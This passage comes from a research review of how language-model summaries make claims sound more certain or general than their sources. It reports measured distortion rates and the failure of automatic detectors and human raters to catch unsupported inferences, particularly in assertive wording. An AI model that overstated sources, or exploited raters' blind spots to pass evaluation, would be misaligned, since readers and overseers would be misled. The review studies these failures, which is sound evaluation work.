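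No instrument reliably measures c for a single sentence, so the researchers compared texts in pairs. They showed the source and the rewrite to another model, GPT-5.4 mini, without revealing which was which. It chose among five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. They swapped the order and asked again. If the model picked one text the first time and the other text the second time, they recorded a tie.

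To test this judge, the researchers had 129 people each compare 20 pairs, from a set of 240, in the same way. People agreed weakly with one another, at about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's answers correlated with the group average at 0.47, while a single person's answers correlated with the average of the others at 0.34. The judge is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the group, but it is often debatable whether a particular sentence has become more certain.

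The main experiments used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Five models paraphrased each one and also rewrote it for a new audience. They rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist would, and the X-ray sentences in plain language for patients. The first four columns of figures show the distortion rate. The last two show how many times a model raised certainty for each time it lowered it.

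| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-rays, paraphrased | X-rays, simplified | Raised per lowered, findings | Raised per lowered, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
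| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama on scientific findings, where they did both about equally often, and Llama on X-ray reports, where it lowered certainty more often. The tendency was strongest where the source was least certain. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the most tentative scientific findings sound more certain.

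The high rates include many slight changes. When the researchers counted only rewrites that the judge called "clearly" more or less certain, the rate for news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. A slight change can also distort a claim without settling it, as when a summary turns "may" into "probably".

Shorter rewrites tended to sound more certain, possibly because shortening a sentence often removes its hedges. But in news rewriting, several models also raised certainty in roughly half of the cases where the length changed by at most one word, so brevity doesn't seem to explain all of the distortion.

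### Larger models and longer texts

Larger models still distorted findings, but their results don't all support the claim that models are biased towards certainty. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7% of findings, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Haiku. Gemini 3.5 Flash distorted 69.5%. GPT-5.4 distorted 46.1%, slightly more than its smallest version, but it made findings sound more certain in only 15.1% of cases and less certain in 31%. Making a finding sound less certain is also unfaithful, but it is the opposite of settling what the source leaves open.

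The tests on whole documents are more relevant because summaries usually condense more than one sentence. When the five smaller models paraphrased or summarized 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match to the original. They raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. This is some of the best evidence that summarizing makes claims sound more certain, but the researchers checked the judge against human ratings only for single sentences, not for whole documents.

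For full X-ray findings, the rates were only 2% to 5%, but *Possible or Definite?* reports far higher ones. The three models it tested wrote handoff summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients. Under ordinary instructions, they kept the original level of certainty for only 34% to 46% of the findings they mentioned. They stated 38% to 45% as definite and added caution to at most about 2%.

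Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. It stated 42% to 45% of findings as definite in *Possible or Definite?*, but changed the certainty of only 3.4% of sentences in the study by Belem and colleagues. Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. Belem and colleagues included every matched sentence in the report, most of which are plain descriptions with no hedge to lose. *Possible or Definite?* counted only findings that came with a marker of certainty, though about a third of these were firm denials such as "no evidence of". It also relied on automatic matching, which may miss a hedge that a model has reworded. Belem and colleagues found that models raised the certainty of 25% to 30% of tentative X-ray sentences taken one at a time. Models therefore probably overstate about a quarter to two-fifths of hedged clinical claims.

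### Repeated rewriting and better prompts

Text often passes through a model more than once, for instance when someone asks for a summary of a summary. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. For scientific findings, nearly all the distortion appeared in the first rewrite. For X-ray reports, it accumulated, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five. In one chain, "there could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present", losing the doubt through changes small enough for a reader to accept.

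Belem and colleagues tried to reduce distortion by adding three instructions one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. Averaged across models, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewriting. The last instruction brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance, but a reader who sees one overstated finding is still misled, even if another finding became too cautious.

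The clinical models also improved when told to preserve hedges. In handoff summaries, the share of findings stated as definite fell from about 40% to between 24% and 29%. The patient versions improved less, to between 34% and 40%, although patients are least able to check the claims. At best, the models kept the original level of certainty for 63% of the findings they mentioned.

### Overgeneralised science

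A summary can also broaden a claim without removing any hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the source abstracts and articles. They checked whether a summary turned a result about particular patients into a statement about a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that a procedure on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no other surgical options. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients.

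Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When models summarized the abstracts, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's contained one, compared with 19 of Claude 2's. The newer models in the study mostly did worse than the older ones. Such changes aren't always misleading, since "the drug lowers blood pressure" is a normal way to report that it did so in a trial. The study tested only whether the broader claims went beyond the source, not whether they were true.

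In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a broad conclusion were about 1.9 times as high when the prompt told models not to introduce any inaccuracies as when it simply asked for a summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and did better with the instruction. The prompts that helped in Belem and colleagues' study named the property to preserve, while this one mentioned only inaccuracy in general, which may explain the different results. Peters and Chin-Yee also found fewer broad conclusions at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random, whereas Belem and colleagues found more distortion there.

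Broad statements also mean different things to different readers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such statements, and warns that chatbots may summarize findings in ways the scientists behind them would consider too broad.

### Comparisons with human writers

Human writers inflate findings too, so models may have learned to do this from published text. Belem and colleagues ran their judge on human-written news sentences matched to their scientific findings, and it found distortion in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models on the same findings. But the journalists had not received the same instructions, and they may have had more context and different editorial aims. The researchers also kept only pairs in which the news sentence closely matched the finding, which could have excluded some of the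 worst human distortions. They present the human figure as a rough check on scale, and it cannot show how much worse models are than people doing the same job.

Peters and Chin-Yee made a closer comparison, between models' summaries of 100 medical articles and *NEJM Journal Watch*'s expert summaries of the same articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. However, the experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have been less careful.

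In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including the 2026 models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Crowd workers rated the human summaries as more faithful on average, but the study did not separate lost hedges or added readings from other errors. On science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers checked claims against the source alone. Their scores rose when outside knowledge counted as support, because the writers had often added true background to help the reader, which only this more lenient check allows.

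## What faithfulness metrics catch and miss

Zhou and colleagues could compare 28 models only because they used another model to do the checking. An automatic check like this is called a faithfulness metric, and it scores how well a source supports a summary. Researchers would need one to find out whether preference training makes models settle more questions that the source leaves open, because people can't read every output from every stage of training. The main kinds of metric work very differently, but all of them can miss a plausible guess.

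### How the main kinds work

An entailment metric uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. SummaC, from 2022, splits the source and the summary into sentences and scores every pair. If e(d, s) is the score for how strongly source sentence d supports summary sentence s, the simplest version of SummaC gives a summary of n sentences the score

(1/n) × Σₛ max_d e(d, s)

It finds the best support for each summary sentence and averages the results. AlignScore, from 2023, also uses the best match but compares each summary sentence with passages of a few hundred words. Its model was trained on many kinds of language task.

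Each summary of Dana and Sam's exchange is one sentence with two halves, and neither message alone supports both. SummaC may therefore mark down summary B, although it is faithful. AlignScore avoids this because both messages fit in one passage, but the problem returns with longer sources. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) ran one detector on whole documents and again on the same documents cut into pieces. It accepted about 6% fewer claims with the pieces, and its verdict changed most often when a claim drew on distant parts of the document.

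The threat in summary A should fail, since it doesn't follow from "I can't keep doing both jobs." But entailment models learn from examples that people labelled, and people may label a very likely conclusion as one that follows. A complaint about two jobs and a talk before Friday strongly suggest that somebody is about to leave, so the model may score the threat as supported. Averaging can also hide a bad sentence in a longer summary. If one sentence scores 0 and four score 1, the summary still scores 0.8.

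Question-answering metrics such as QAFactEval pick out names and other noun phrases in the summary. For each one, a model writes a question whose answer is that phrase. A second model answers the questions from the source alone or marks them unanswerable, and the metric compares its answers with the phrases from the summary.

For summary A, the questions might be "Who is threatening to quit?" and "When does Sam want to talk?" An accurate model would mark the first question as unanswerable from the messages, but a less accurate one would return "Dana", since only Dana complains about work. That answer matches the summary, and the metric misses the threat because it compares only answers and the threat is in the question.

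Researchers can also use a language model as a judge. Ramprasad and colleagues tried an existing prompt that has the model answer yes or no to whether a summary is consistent with its source, meaning that the source supports all the information in the summary. The model can use the whole exchange to identify who "I" is. But it can also infer, as a person would, why Dana might be about to quit, and then count that inference as support. The prompt doesn't specify whether a hint in the source is enough to support a claim.

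### Results on plausible guesses

Researchers usually report a detector's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries it accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it flags. A detector that accepts every summary scores 50%, the same as random guessing, because it gets all the faithful summaries right and all the unfaithful ones wrong.

Ramprasad and colleagues tested detectors on summaries of the everyday conversations, including the one where GPT-4's summary added that Johnny was "their son". They compared results on summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca with those on summaries by older, smaller models.

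| Detector | Older models' summaries | GPT-4's and Alpaca's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simplest version | 43% | 50% |
| SummaC, version with a trained scoring layer | 51% | 47% |
| QuestEval, a question-answering metric | 48% | 49% |
| QAFactEval | 45% | 40% |
| ChatGPT, one yes-or-no question | 73% | 60% |
| ChatGPT, asked to list unsupported text | 73% | 64% |
| ChatGPT, a separate prompt for each type of error | 74% | 68% |

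The entailment and question-answering metrics did no better than chance, but their results may be understated. The paper describes counting scores above a cut-off as errors, although a high score on these metrics normally means a more faithful summary. If the researchers did run the test that way, and didn't just misdescribe it, QAFactEval's 40% would be 60% when scored correctly, which is still weak.

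ChatGPT did much better on the older models' summaries than on the newer ones, where plausible guesses made up far more of the errors. Ramprasad and colleagues report that it detected these guesses noticeably better when a separate prompt defined circumstantial inference and told it to look for examples. With a few worked examples added, balanced accuracy on the newer summaries reached 70%. But this version found only about 31% of the text that the linguists had marked as wrong, across all error types, and only about 36% of the text it flagged matched their marks.

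Detectors did similarly poorly on FaithBench. Bao and colleagues tested 12 of them, and balanced accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%, with GPT-4 Turbo the best. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose cases on which five popular detectors disagreed, so at least one of the five had to be wrong about each case. But three MiniCheck detectors, which weren't used to select the cases, still scored only about 50% to 55%. The test also counted benign additions as faithful, so detectors lost points for flagging them.

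Ding and colleagues got much better results from GPT-5 on VeriGray. GPT-5 reached 82.5% after they removed the sentences labelled out-dependent or ambiguous. It caught 71% of the unfaithful sentences, and about 70% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. These figures may slightly overstate its performance, because the annotators had rechecked any of these labels that differed from the output of GPT-5 or one of four other models.

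When the test included the borderline sentences and required exact labels, GPT-5 and the other prompted models missed most of the out-dependent and ambiguous ones. They usually labeled out-dependent sentences as faithful. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models draw on their own knowledge, such as what a green jacket means in golf, without detecting that they are doing so. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the web pages the annotators had consulted, its out-dependent labels became more accurate, but it did not find more of these sentences.

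The fabricated class, which would include Dana's threat, stayed in the main test. But Ding and colleagues give no separate result for plausible guesses, so GPT-5 may catch more or fewer than 71% of them. The safest use of the detector is to trust only the sentences it labels "explicitly supported". With the web pages, GPT-5 gave this label to over 60% of sentences, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. People then don't need to check paraphrases, but they still have to judge the inferences.

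### Copied words and valid conclusions

Detectors also reject inferences they should accept. Godbole and Jia tested five detectors, including GPT-4 Turbo and three MiniCheck models, on 11 datasets of claims that people had checked against documents. For each claim, they measured the share of its two-word sequences that appear in the document.

A detector that relies on this overlap can accept a false claim and reject a true one, as two invented claims about Dana and Sam show. "Sam can't keep doing both jobs" is false, but four of its five two-word sequences appear in Dana's message. "Dana has two jobs" follows from the message but shares no two-word sequence with it.

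In summaries and long answers, the detectors Godbole and Jia tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the document. They also tended to reject supported claims that used different wording. Godbole and Jia warn that such detectors may penalise models for avoiding verbatim copying and for drawing valid conclusions.

They did not test resolved questions separately, but the bias probably affects some of these more than others. Dana's threat shares very little wording with the messages, so a detector might flag it, though partly for its wording rather than its lack of support. The "because" in the parking garage summary and a "possible" dropped from a doctor's note are harder to catch, since almost every other word can come from the source.

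Two detectors with similar overall scores can also flag different claims. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 76% and the best MiniCheck model 77%, but on 5 of 14 datasets (Godbole and Jia had split one of the 11 into four), they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either flagged. A researcher looking for resolved questions could therefore get a very different impression depending on which detector's list they used.

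### When competent readers disagree

To test a detector, researchers need a right answer for every sentence, so they have to turn readers' disagreements into labels. In *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization*, Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi (2026) had six students label 1,938 sentences from summaries of news articles. The 149 sentences that only one student objected to got no final label. A sentence counted as unfaithful if two or more students objected and most of those who objected named the same type of error. A sentence that four of the six accepted could therefore get the same final label as one that all six rejected.

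One article reported that Americans would fly to space from the United States for the first time in nine years. A summary dropped "from the United States", which made the claim broader. Two students said the summary misused information from the article, two said it added information, one called it a bad paraphrase, and one accepted it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement on whether sentences were faithful was 0.39 when they worked alone and 0.51 when they could see one another's labels and reconsider.

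A yes-or-no label doesn't record this kind of disagreement. A detector that agrees with the minority's reading counts as wrong, even if that reading is reasonable. Training a detector on such labels also trains it to treat every sentence as having one correct verdict.

Koupaee and colleagues built a detector that can return the verdict "ambiguous" as well as "faithful" or "unfaithful". It assigns two copies of a language model the starting position that the summary is faithful and two the position that it isn't, whatever verdict they would have given on their own. In each round, every copy reads the source, the summary and the others' arguments, then gives a verdict with reasons. The debate stops when all four agree or after three rounds. If they still disagree, further copies of the model read the arguments, each in a different order, and decide by majority vote.

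On summaries of meetings, having copies of a model debate from assigned positions raised balanced accuracy from 68% for a single model to 75%, and combining three separate debates raised it to 78%. Debates without assigned positions reached only 69%, so most of the gain came from making some copies argue for a verdict they might not have considered. The debates caught more errors but also rejected more summaries that were faithful, perhaps because a model told to find fault can usually find something to criticize.

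Another model reads the debate along with a list of types of ambiguity, and labels the sentence ambiguous if it finds sound arguments on both sides. This method reached 71% balanced accuracy against the linguists' labels. A model with the list but no debate reached 59%. Asking a model 41 times whether the summary was faithful, and treating a near-even split as a sign of ambiguity, reached only 52%, possibly because a model can miss the same alternative reading every time.

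Summary A might well be labeled ambiguous. One side could argue that someone who can't go on with both jobs is clearly preparing to leave, and the other could reply that Dana never mentions leaving. That label is more informative than a yes, but it is too lenient for a summary that states the threat as fact.

Koupaee and colleagues recommend removing ambiguous sentences before measuring faithfulness. When they did so, detectors agreed better with human labels. This makes the test of detectors fairer, but it could also remove many of the sentences that settle what the source leaves open. A model could then write more such sentences without changing its faithfulness score.

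### How the annotation rules decide the result

Annotators can agree almost perfectly and still not count settling an open question as an error, if their instructions allow it. *LongNovel* (2026) tests detectors on summaries of long stretches of fiction, and under its annotation guidelines, reasonable inference and simplified motives are not hallucinations. In one of its examples, a general's army is stuck in the snow and will be at its strongest in spring. The summary states that he is expected to march south in spring, which counts as a reasonable inference under the guidelines.

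In another example, a character sneers that a disgraced official who once framed his father got what he deserved. The summary says the character felt satisfied after the official's execution, which the guidelines treat as a hallucination because it invents a mental state. Both summaries draw a plausible conclusion from hints, but the guidelines allow reasonable predictions and forbid invented feelings.

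The instructions for the detectors are similarly lenient. A model scores each summary from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or higher counts as free of hallucination. A summary with "over-inferences or slight semantic shifts" gets a 4, and one that changes the tone or degree of a claim, or simplifies its causes, gets a 3.

Under these rules, the "because" in the parking garage summary would probably pass, since the guidelines accept a cause that makes sense in context. A dropped "possible" could pass as a change of degree. "Their son Johnny" would fail, because the guidelines forbid invented family ties. Dana's threat could pass or fail, depending on whether the annotator saw it as a simplified motive or an invented act.

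The two annotators who checked 204 of *LongNovel*'s summaries had an agreement of 0.90, far above the Japanese students' 0.39. But they compared each hallucinated summary side by side with a clean version, and the procedure was meant to filter out ambiguous or very subjective cases. The researchers had also planted many of the errors. The high agreement shows that people can apply the rules to clear cases, but it is little evidence of how well they would agree on borderline inferences.

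The best single detector, DeepSeek-v4-flash, reached 83% balanced accuracy on the longest texts. A detector that flagged every over-inference would have scored worse, because *LongNovel* treats those summaries as correct. Ramprasad and colleagues counted plausible guesses as errors, so flagging them would have raised a detector's score on their test. Annotators of the Japanese dataset gave a separate label to rewording that shifts the meaning, such as turning "suggested" into "warned", and did not count it as hallucination.

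### Measuring a change

Suppose a share r of a model's summaries resolve an open question. A detector flags these with probability s and all other summaries with probability f. The share it flags is then

r × s + (1 − r) × f

If training raises r, the share of flagged summaries rises by (s − f) times the increase in r. Balanced accuracy at telling the two groups apart is (s + 1 − f) / 2, so s − f is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

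At 50% balanced accuracy, s − f is zero, and the detector would show no change even if the share of summaries that settle open questions doubled. At 58%, FaithBench's best result, a rise in that share from 10% to 20% would appear as a rise of 1.6 percentage points. At 82.5%, it would appear as 6.5 points. These figures use balanced accuracy measured on errors in general. The calculation needs a detector's accuracy on resolved questions alone, which neither FaithBench nor VeriGray reports.

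The calculation also assumes that training doesn't change s and f, but it may. Preference training changes how a model writes, and detectors react to wording. If the trained model paraphrases more, a detector may flag more of its faithful sentences, and the model will look less faithful without settling any more of what the source leaves open. If it copies more, the opposite can happen.

Godbole and Jia used faithfulness detectors to compare models. On summaries of media interviews, all five detectors had balanced accuracies between 68% and 72%, but three underestimated every model's error rate and the other two overestimated it. Across eight datasets, GPT-4 Turbo, used as a detector, gave the wrong result on whether two models differed significantly in 26% of pairs. It never ranked a significantly better model below a worse one, so it would probably still show whether a large change in faithfulness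 was an improvement or a decline.

The difference between s and f also limits how useful a metric can be as a training signal. If the difference is zero, leaving a question open does not raise a model's score on average. If the metric penalises valid conclusions that are worded differently from the source, training on it could just teach the model to copy the source.

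## Whether raters notice an unsupported reading

People may often miss the same unsupported readings that detectors miss, although researchers score detectors against human labels on the assumption that people catch them. A rater who accepts the summary with Dana's threat may not have noticed that the model added the threat, or may have noticed and thought it harmless. One way to find out which is to point out the addition and see whether the rater's verdict changes.

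### Errors that are obvious once pointed out

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested how many errors people miss in summaries of short stories. They built the collection of Reddit stories and model-written summaries that the later study of ambiguity also used. The stories average 767 words and the summaries 139, so a rater can read both in a few minutes.

The researchers first hired four people from each of two freelancing websites, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork. A summary counted as faithful if at least three of the four found it consistent with its story. The Mechanical Turk workers rated 97% of the summaries faithful and the Upwork workers 64%, while the researchers rated 45% faithful. These figures seem to cover only the 33 summaries by older models, since the researchers rated 55% of the full set faithful.

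For the main test, three Upwork workers judged every sentence of all 96 summaries and explained each error they found. Their agreement was 0.85, high enough that researchers would normally treat the labels as correct. Three of the researchers then judged the summaries without seeing those labels and settled each disagreement through discussion. In a third check, GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary, and three new Upwork workers read the list before giving a verdict.

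After reviewing and merging the results, the researchers counted 60 unfaithful summaries. The first three workers had caught 35 of them, the researchers 43, and the workers with GPT-4's list 50. But the workers with the list had rejected 15 of the 36 faithful summaries. The other two groups have no false alarms by this count, but only because the researchers accepted every error that either group reported.

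In two of the errors, the summary settled something the story leaves open. One summary said that a beam of light abducted a man "from his car", though nothing in the story places him in a car. All three groups caught this error. Another said that a rescue team was about to leave when its radio came on, though in the story the team members only look at each other. Only the workers with GPT-4's list caught this one. Subbiah and colleagues found that people tended to catch errors about main events but miss errors in small details and subtle changes of meaning.

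Most of the other errors the researchers describe contradict the story, such as giving the wrong number of coins in a trade. The researchers also left out some of the most relevant cases. They told raters to ignore commentary, meaning sentences that interpret a story's themes, and removed stories whose ambiguity kept the researchers themselves from agreeing. The result shows that people overlook unfaithful statements in general, but it gives no separate rate for statements that settle what the story leaves open.

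People may also accept that something is an error because they have been given an argument for it. In one story, a woman curses the narrator's father and the narrator suffers for it. GPT-4 argued that the narrator was not a victim of the curse because it was aimed at the father. The workers accepted this argument, although the narrator complains of having been cursed.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) found similar oversights by raters of news summaries. They had GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check 1,835 summaries from two older datasets, quote any unsupported words and give a reason. Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 cases in which the two models and the original label did not all agree. In 44 of these, both models had flagged a summary that the original expert raters had passed, and the reviewers agreed with the models in 43.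 In the larger dataset, a summary passed only if all three experts had given it full marks for consistency, so all three had missed any error the reviewers confirmed in a passed summary from that dataset.

The reviewers could see the models' arguments, which may have swayed them as GPT-4's list swayed the Upwork workers. But in 13 of the 40 cases where both models found no fault with a summary that the experts had faulted, the reviewers sided with the experts.

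Such misses were also less common in news than in fiction. The experts had missed an error in about a tenth of the summaries they passed in the larger dataset, assuming the disputes that nobody reviewed were like the reviewed ones. The Upwork workers had missed an error in 25 (about 40%) of the 61 story summaries they passed.

### Overlooking or forgiving

A rater may also notice an error but pass the summary because the rest of it is right. A metric that averages sentence scores can pass such a summary too. *Averaging Bias* tests whether human labels are closer to such an average or to a strict rule that fails a summary for one unsupported sentence. It uses five language models to judge individual sentences in four datasets. On two datasets, the average correlated better with the human labels than the strict rule did with all five models. On the other two, it did so with three of the five.

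One person then checked sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful. Of 78 such sentences, 61 were unfaithful, though some of these were only stray text from a web page. The labels don't show whether the original raters overlooked the unfaithful sentences or noticed them and accepted the summaries anyway.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, come closer to separating the two. Their models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions from specifications and answered how-to questions. In the first experiment, one group of crowd workers scored 900 outputs for quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked whether each output contained any of ten types of error, including factual errors and "inconsistency", which means misrepresenting the request. In the summarization task,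 the request includes the article, so an inconsistent summary is one that is unfaithful to the article.

The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score:

quality ≈ b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Here b is the predicted score of an output without errors, e₁ is 1 if the second group marked the first type of error and 0 otherwise, and w₁ is the number of points that this error subtracts. The fitting method, lasso regression, sets very small weights to zero. Six of the ten types had nonzero weights. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the predicted score the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less.

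The low weight may partly reflect errors that the first group missed, so it doesn't prove that those raters tolerated unfaithfulness. Nobody had asked them to look for errors, whereas the second group marked them. The second group also gave quality scores, which followed almost every type of error more closely than the first group's scores did. Raters therefore seem to penalise errors more when they have just checked for them.

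But a person's two judgements may also match because both reflect the same general impression. The researchers found signs of this when they included some responses written for a different request. Raters marked more factual errors in these, although the request doesn't affect whether a statement is true.

### How assertive wording hides errors

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied how confident the outputs sounded by telling the models to be either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Raters could not see these instructions. As before, one group scored quality and another marked errors. A third group rated how assertive each output was. The experiment covered 1,500 outputs, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

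The table shows the share of outputs in which each side found an error. It leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24%.

| Hidden instruction | Inconsistency, crowd workers | Inconsistency, researchers | Factual errors, crowd workers | Factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
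| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive outputs, where the crowd workers found the fewest. Crowd workers marked inconsistency at 58% of the researchers' rate in cautious outputs but at only 13% in assertive ones. They had instructions to look for each type of error separately and to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they seem not to have noticed the errors they left unmarked. Telling the models to use simple or complex language changed the gap between the two groups much less.

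Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with quality scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. Raters may like assertive outputs, or good outputs may sound more assertive. The form could have strengthened this correlation by labelling the assertiveness question "Persuasiveness", since a good answer is usually persuasive.

The 300 expert checks came from the researchers, who knew what they were testing. The published results pool all three tasks, though only one involved summaries and the how-to questions had no source text. Most importantly for the second premise, the experiment varied tone, not whether an output settled an open question. A cautious summary such as "Dana is perhaps threatening to quit" still adds a threat. The results suggest that raters would miss the threat more often in confident wording, but the experiment didn't test this.

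Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. The models differ in many other ways, so the researchers treat this as preliminary evidence about the effect of training. The comparison does show that a model can score well while sounding less assertive.

Raters who treat a confident tone as a sign that a model has good grounds may be misled. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) studied explanations of whether political statements were true. They found that how assertive an explanation sounded to people was only weakly related to the model's internal certainty.

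### Remembering what a text implied

A rater who reads the source and then the summary, without rechecking the source, compares the summary with what they remember. Their memory may already include the reading that the summary adds.

Psychologists study this with sentences that suggest more than they state. *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* gives the example of a karate champion who hits a cinder block. Readers tend to infer that the block broke, but the sentence only implies this, since adding "but did not break it" still makes sense. By the same test, Dana's threat is at most implied, since "Dana can't keep doing both jobs but isn't threatening to quit" also makes sense.

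*Context Breeds False Memories for Indeterminate Sentences* (Riven and de Almeida, 2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing whether people notice when a sentence settles what the source left open. In it, 72 students listened to short stories. In one story, Lisa curls up on the sofa with a new novel and a cup of coffee. The story continues, "Lisa began the book", which leaves open what she began to do with it. The students saw one of three sentences and had to decide whether they had heard exactly those words: "Lisa began the book", "Lisa began reading the book" or "Lisa began writing the book".

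The students were right at least 94% of the time when the test came straight after the sentence. After another 25 seconds of the story, they accepted the version with "reading" about as often as the original, roughly half the time each, and were just as confident about it. They still usually rejected the version with "writing".

The students took longer over the version with "reading" than over the original. Riven and de Almeida take this as a sign that some memory of the original wording survived and competed with the inference.

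This would explain why raters miss plausible guesses in particular. Someone who has read Dana's message would probably notice if a summary said Dana was moving to Peru, but may remember the threat as part of the message. The students could not go back to the story, though, while a rater usually has the source on the screen. The experiment shows what can happen when raters rely on memory, but not how many raters do so.

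### How far raters agree

Agreement among raters is a poor guide to whether they notice errors. The three workers in *STORYSUMM* agreed closely on individual sentences but together missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. The three researchers judged whole summaries and initially all agreed on only 46% of them, but they found more of the errors.

*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 studies in which people looked for hallucinations. Twenty-seven of them didn't report how well raters agreed. The survey classed agreement as high in 20 of the other 37, medium in 15 and low in two, but researchers who found poor agreement may have chosen not to publish it. Only six of the 64 studies gave examples in their guidelines for raters, so in most of the studies raters may have had to decide for themselves whether a plausible guess counted as a hallucination.

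Raters tend to agree most on errors that researchers produced on purpose, like many of those in *LongNovel*. In *PerHalluEval* (2025), a Persian dataset built to contain hallucinations, agreement among three raters reached 0.91 on summaries. They might agree less on a guess that a model made while trying to write a good summary.

Raters can also mark errors where there are none. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 crowd workers to mark errors in short hotel descriptions that a model had written from longer ones. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and two workers given the same text seldom marked the same words. Experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't find a fact in a long source marked it as unsupported.

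Raters who wrongly object to supported statements don't make up for raters who miss unsupported ones. If raters object to both kinds of statement alike, their ratings become noisier and a summary gains little by leaving a question open.

### What checking costs in time

In *STORYSUMM*, the three researchers spent about ten hours on the 96 summaries, or just over six minutes each, and still missed 17 of the 60 unfaithful ones. At that pace, forty pairs of similar summaries would take more than eight hours.

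Crowd workers work much faster. Hosking and colleagues paid them 30 pence to score the quality of two outputs and 60 pence to check them for errors, and median earnings were just over £13 an hour. This implies that workers spent less than a minute and a half scoring a pair for quality and less than three minutes checking one for errors. At that speed, a rater scoring quality would finish forty pairs in under an hour, with little time to go back to Dana's message and look for the threat.

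## What raters choose when they compare summaries and answers

Raters have to choose between two outputs whether or not they notice an unsupported reading. The third premise is that they tend to prefer the one that settles a question the source leaves open. In the experiment closest to testing this, they usually preferred the one that did not settle it.

### Rewriting interpretations out of a summary

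Subbiah and colleagues ran this experiment as part of their work on short stories. They wanted to evaluate summary sentences without making readers who reasonably disagree label each one "faithful" or "unfaithful". Their method, the Ambiguity Rewrite Metric, gives a language model the story, the summary and one sentence from the summary. The model repeats the sentence if it is clear and accurate, and otherwise fixes it with as few edits as possible.

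A sentence counts as ambiguous if the model changes it, and as clear otherwise. The number of words changed, or of points in the model's explanation, shows how much it found to fix. In the summary of the abduction story, the rewrite replaces "aliens" with wording that matches the story's "strange figure(s)". The paper calls this resolving an ambiguity because it removes a doubtful word, but it also reopens the question of what the figures were, which the summary had settled.

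When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rewriting, the metric reached 69% balanced accuracy at finding sentences the researchers had labelled ambiguous, compared with 66% for the best ordinary prompt. However, Claude rewrote 341 of the 568 sentences, so it probably changed many that were fine.

To test whether people liked the edits, the researchers used a prompt aimed at subjective wording. Three Upwork workers read a story and a summary that contained either the original sentence or the rewrite, chosen at random. They first judged whether that sentence was faithful to the story. Then they saw the other version and chose the better of the two.

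| Result | Original sentences | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| All three workers gave the same verdict on faithfulness | 36% | 57% |
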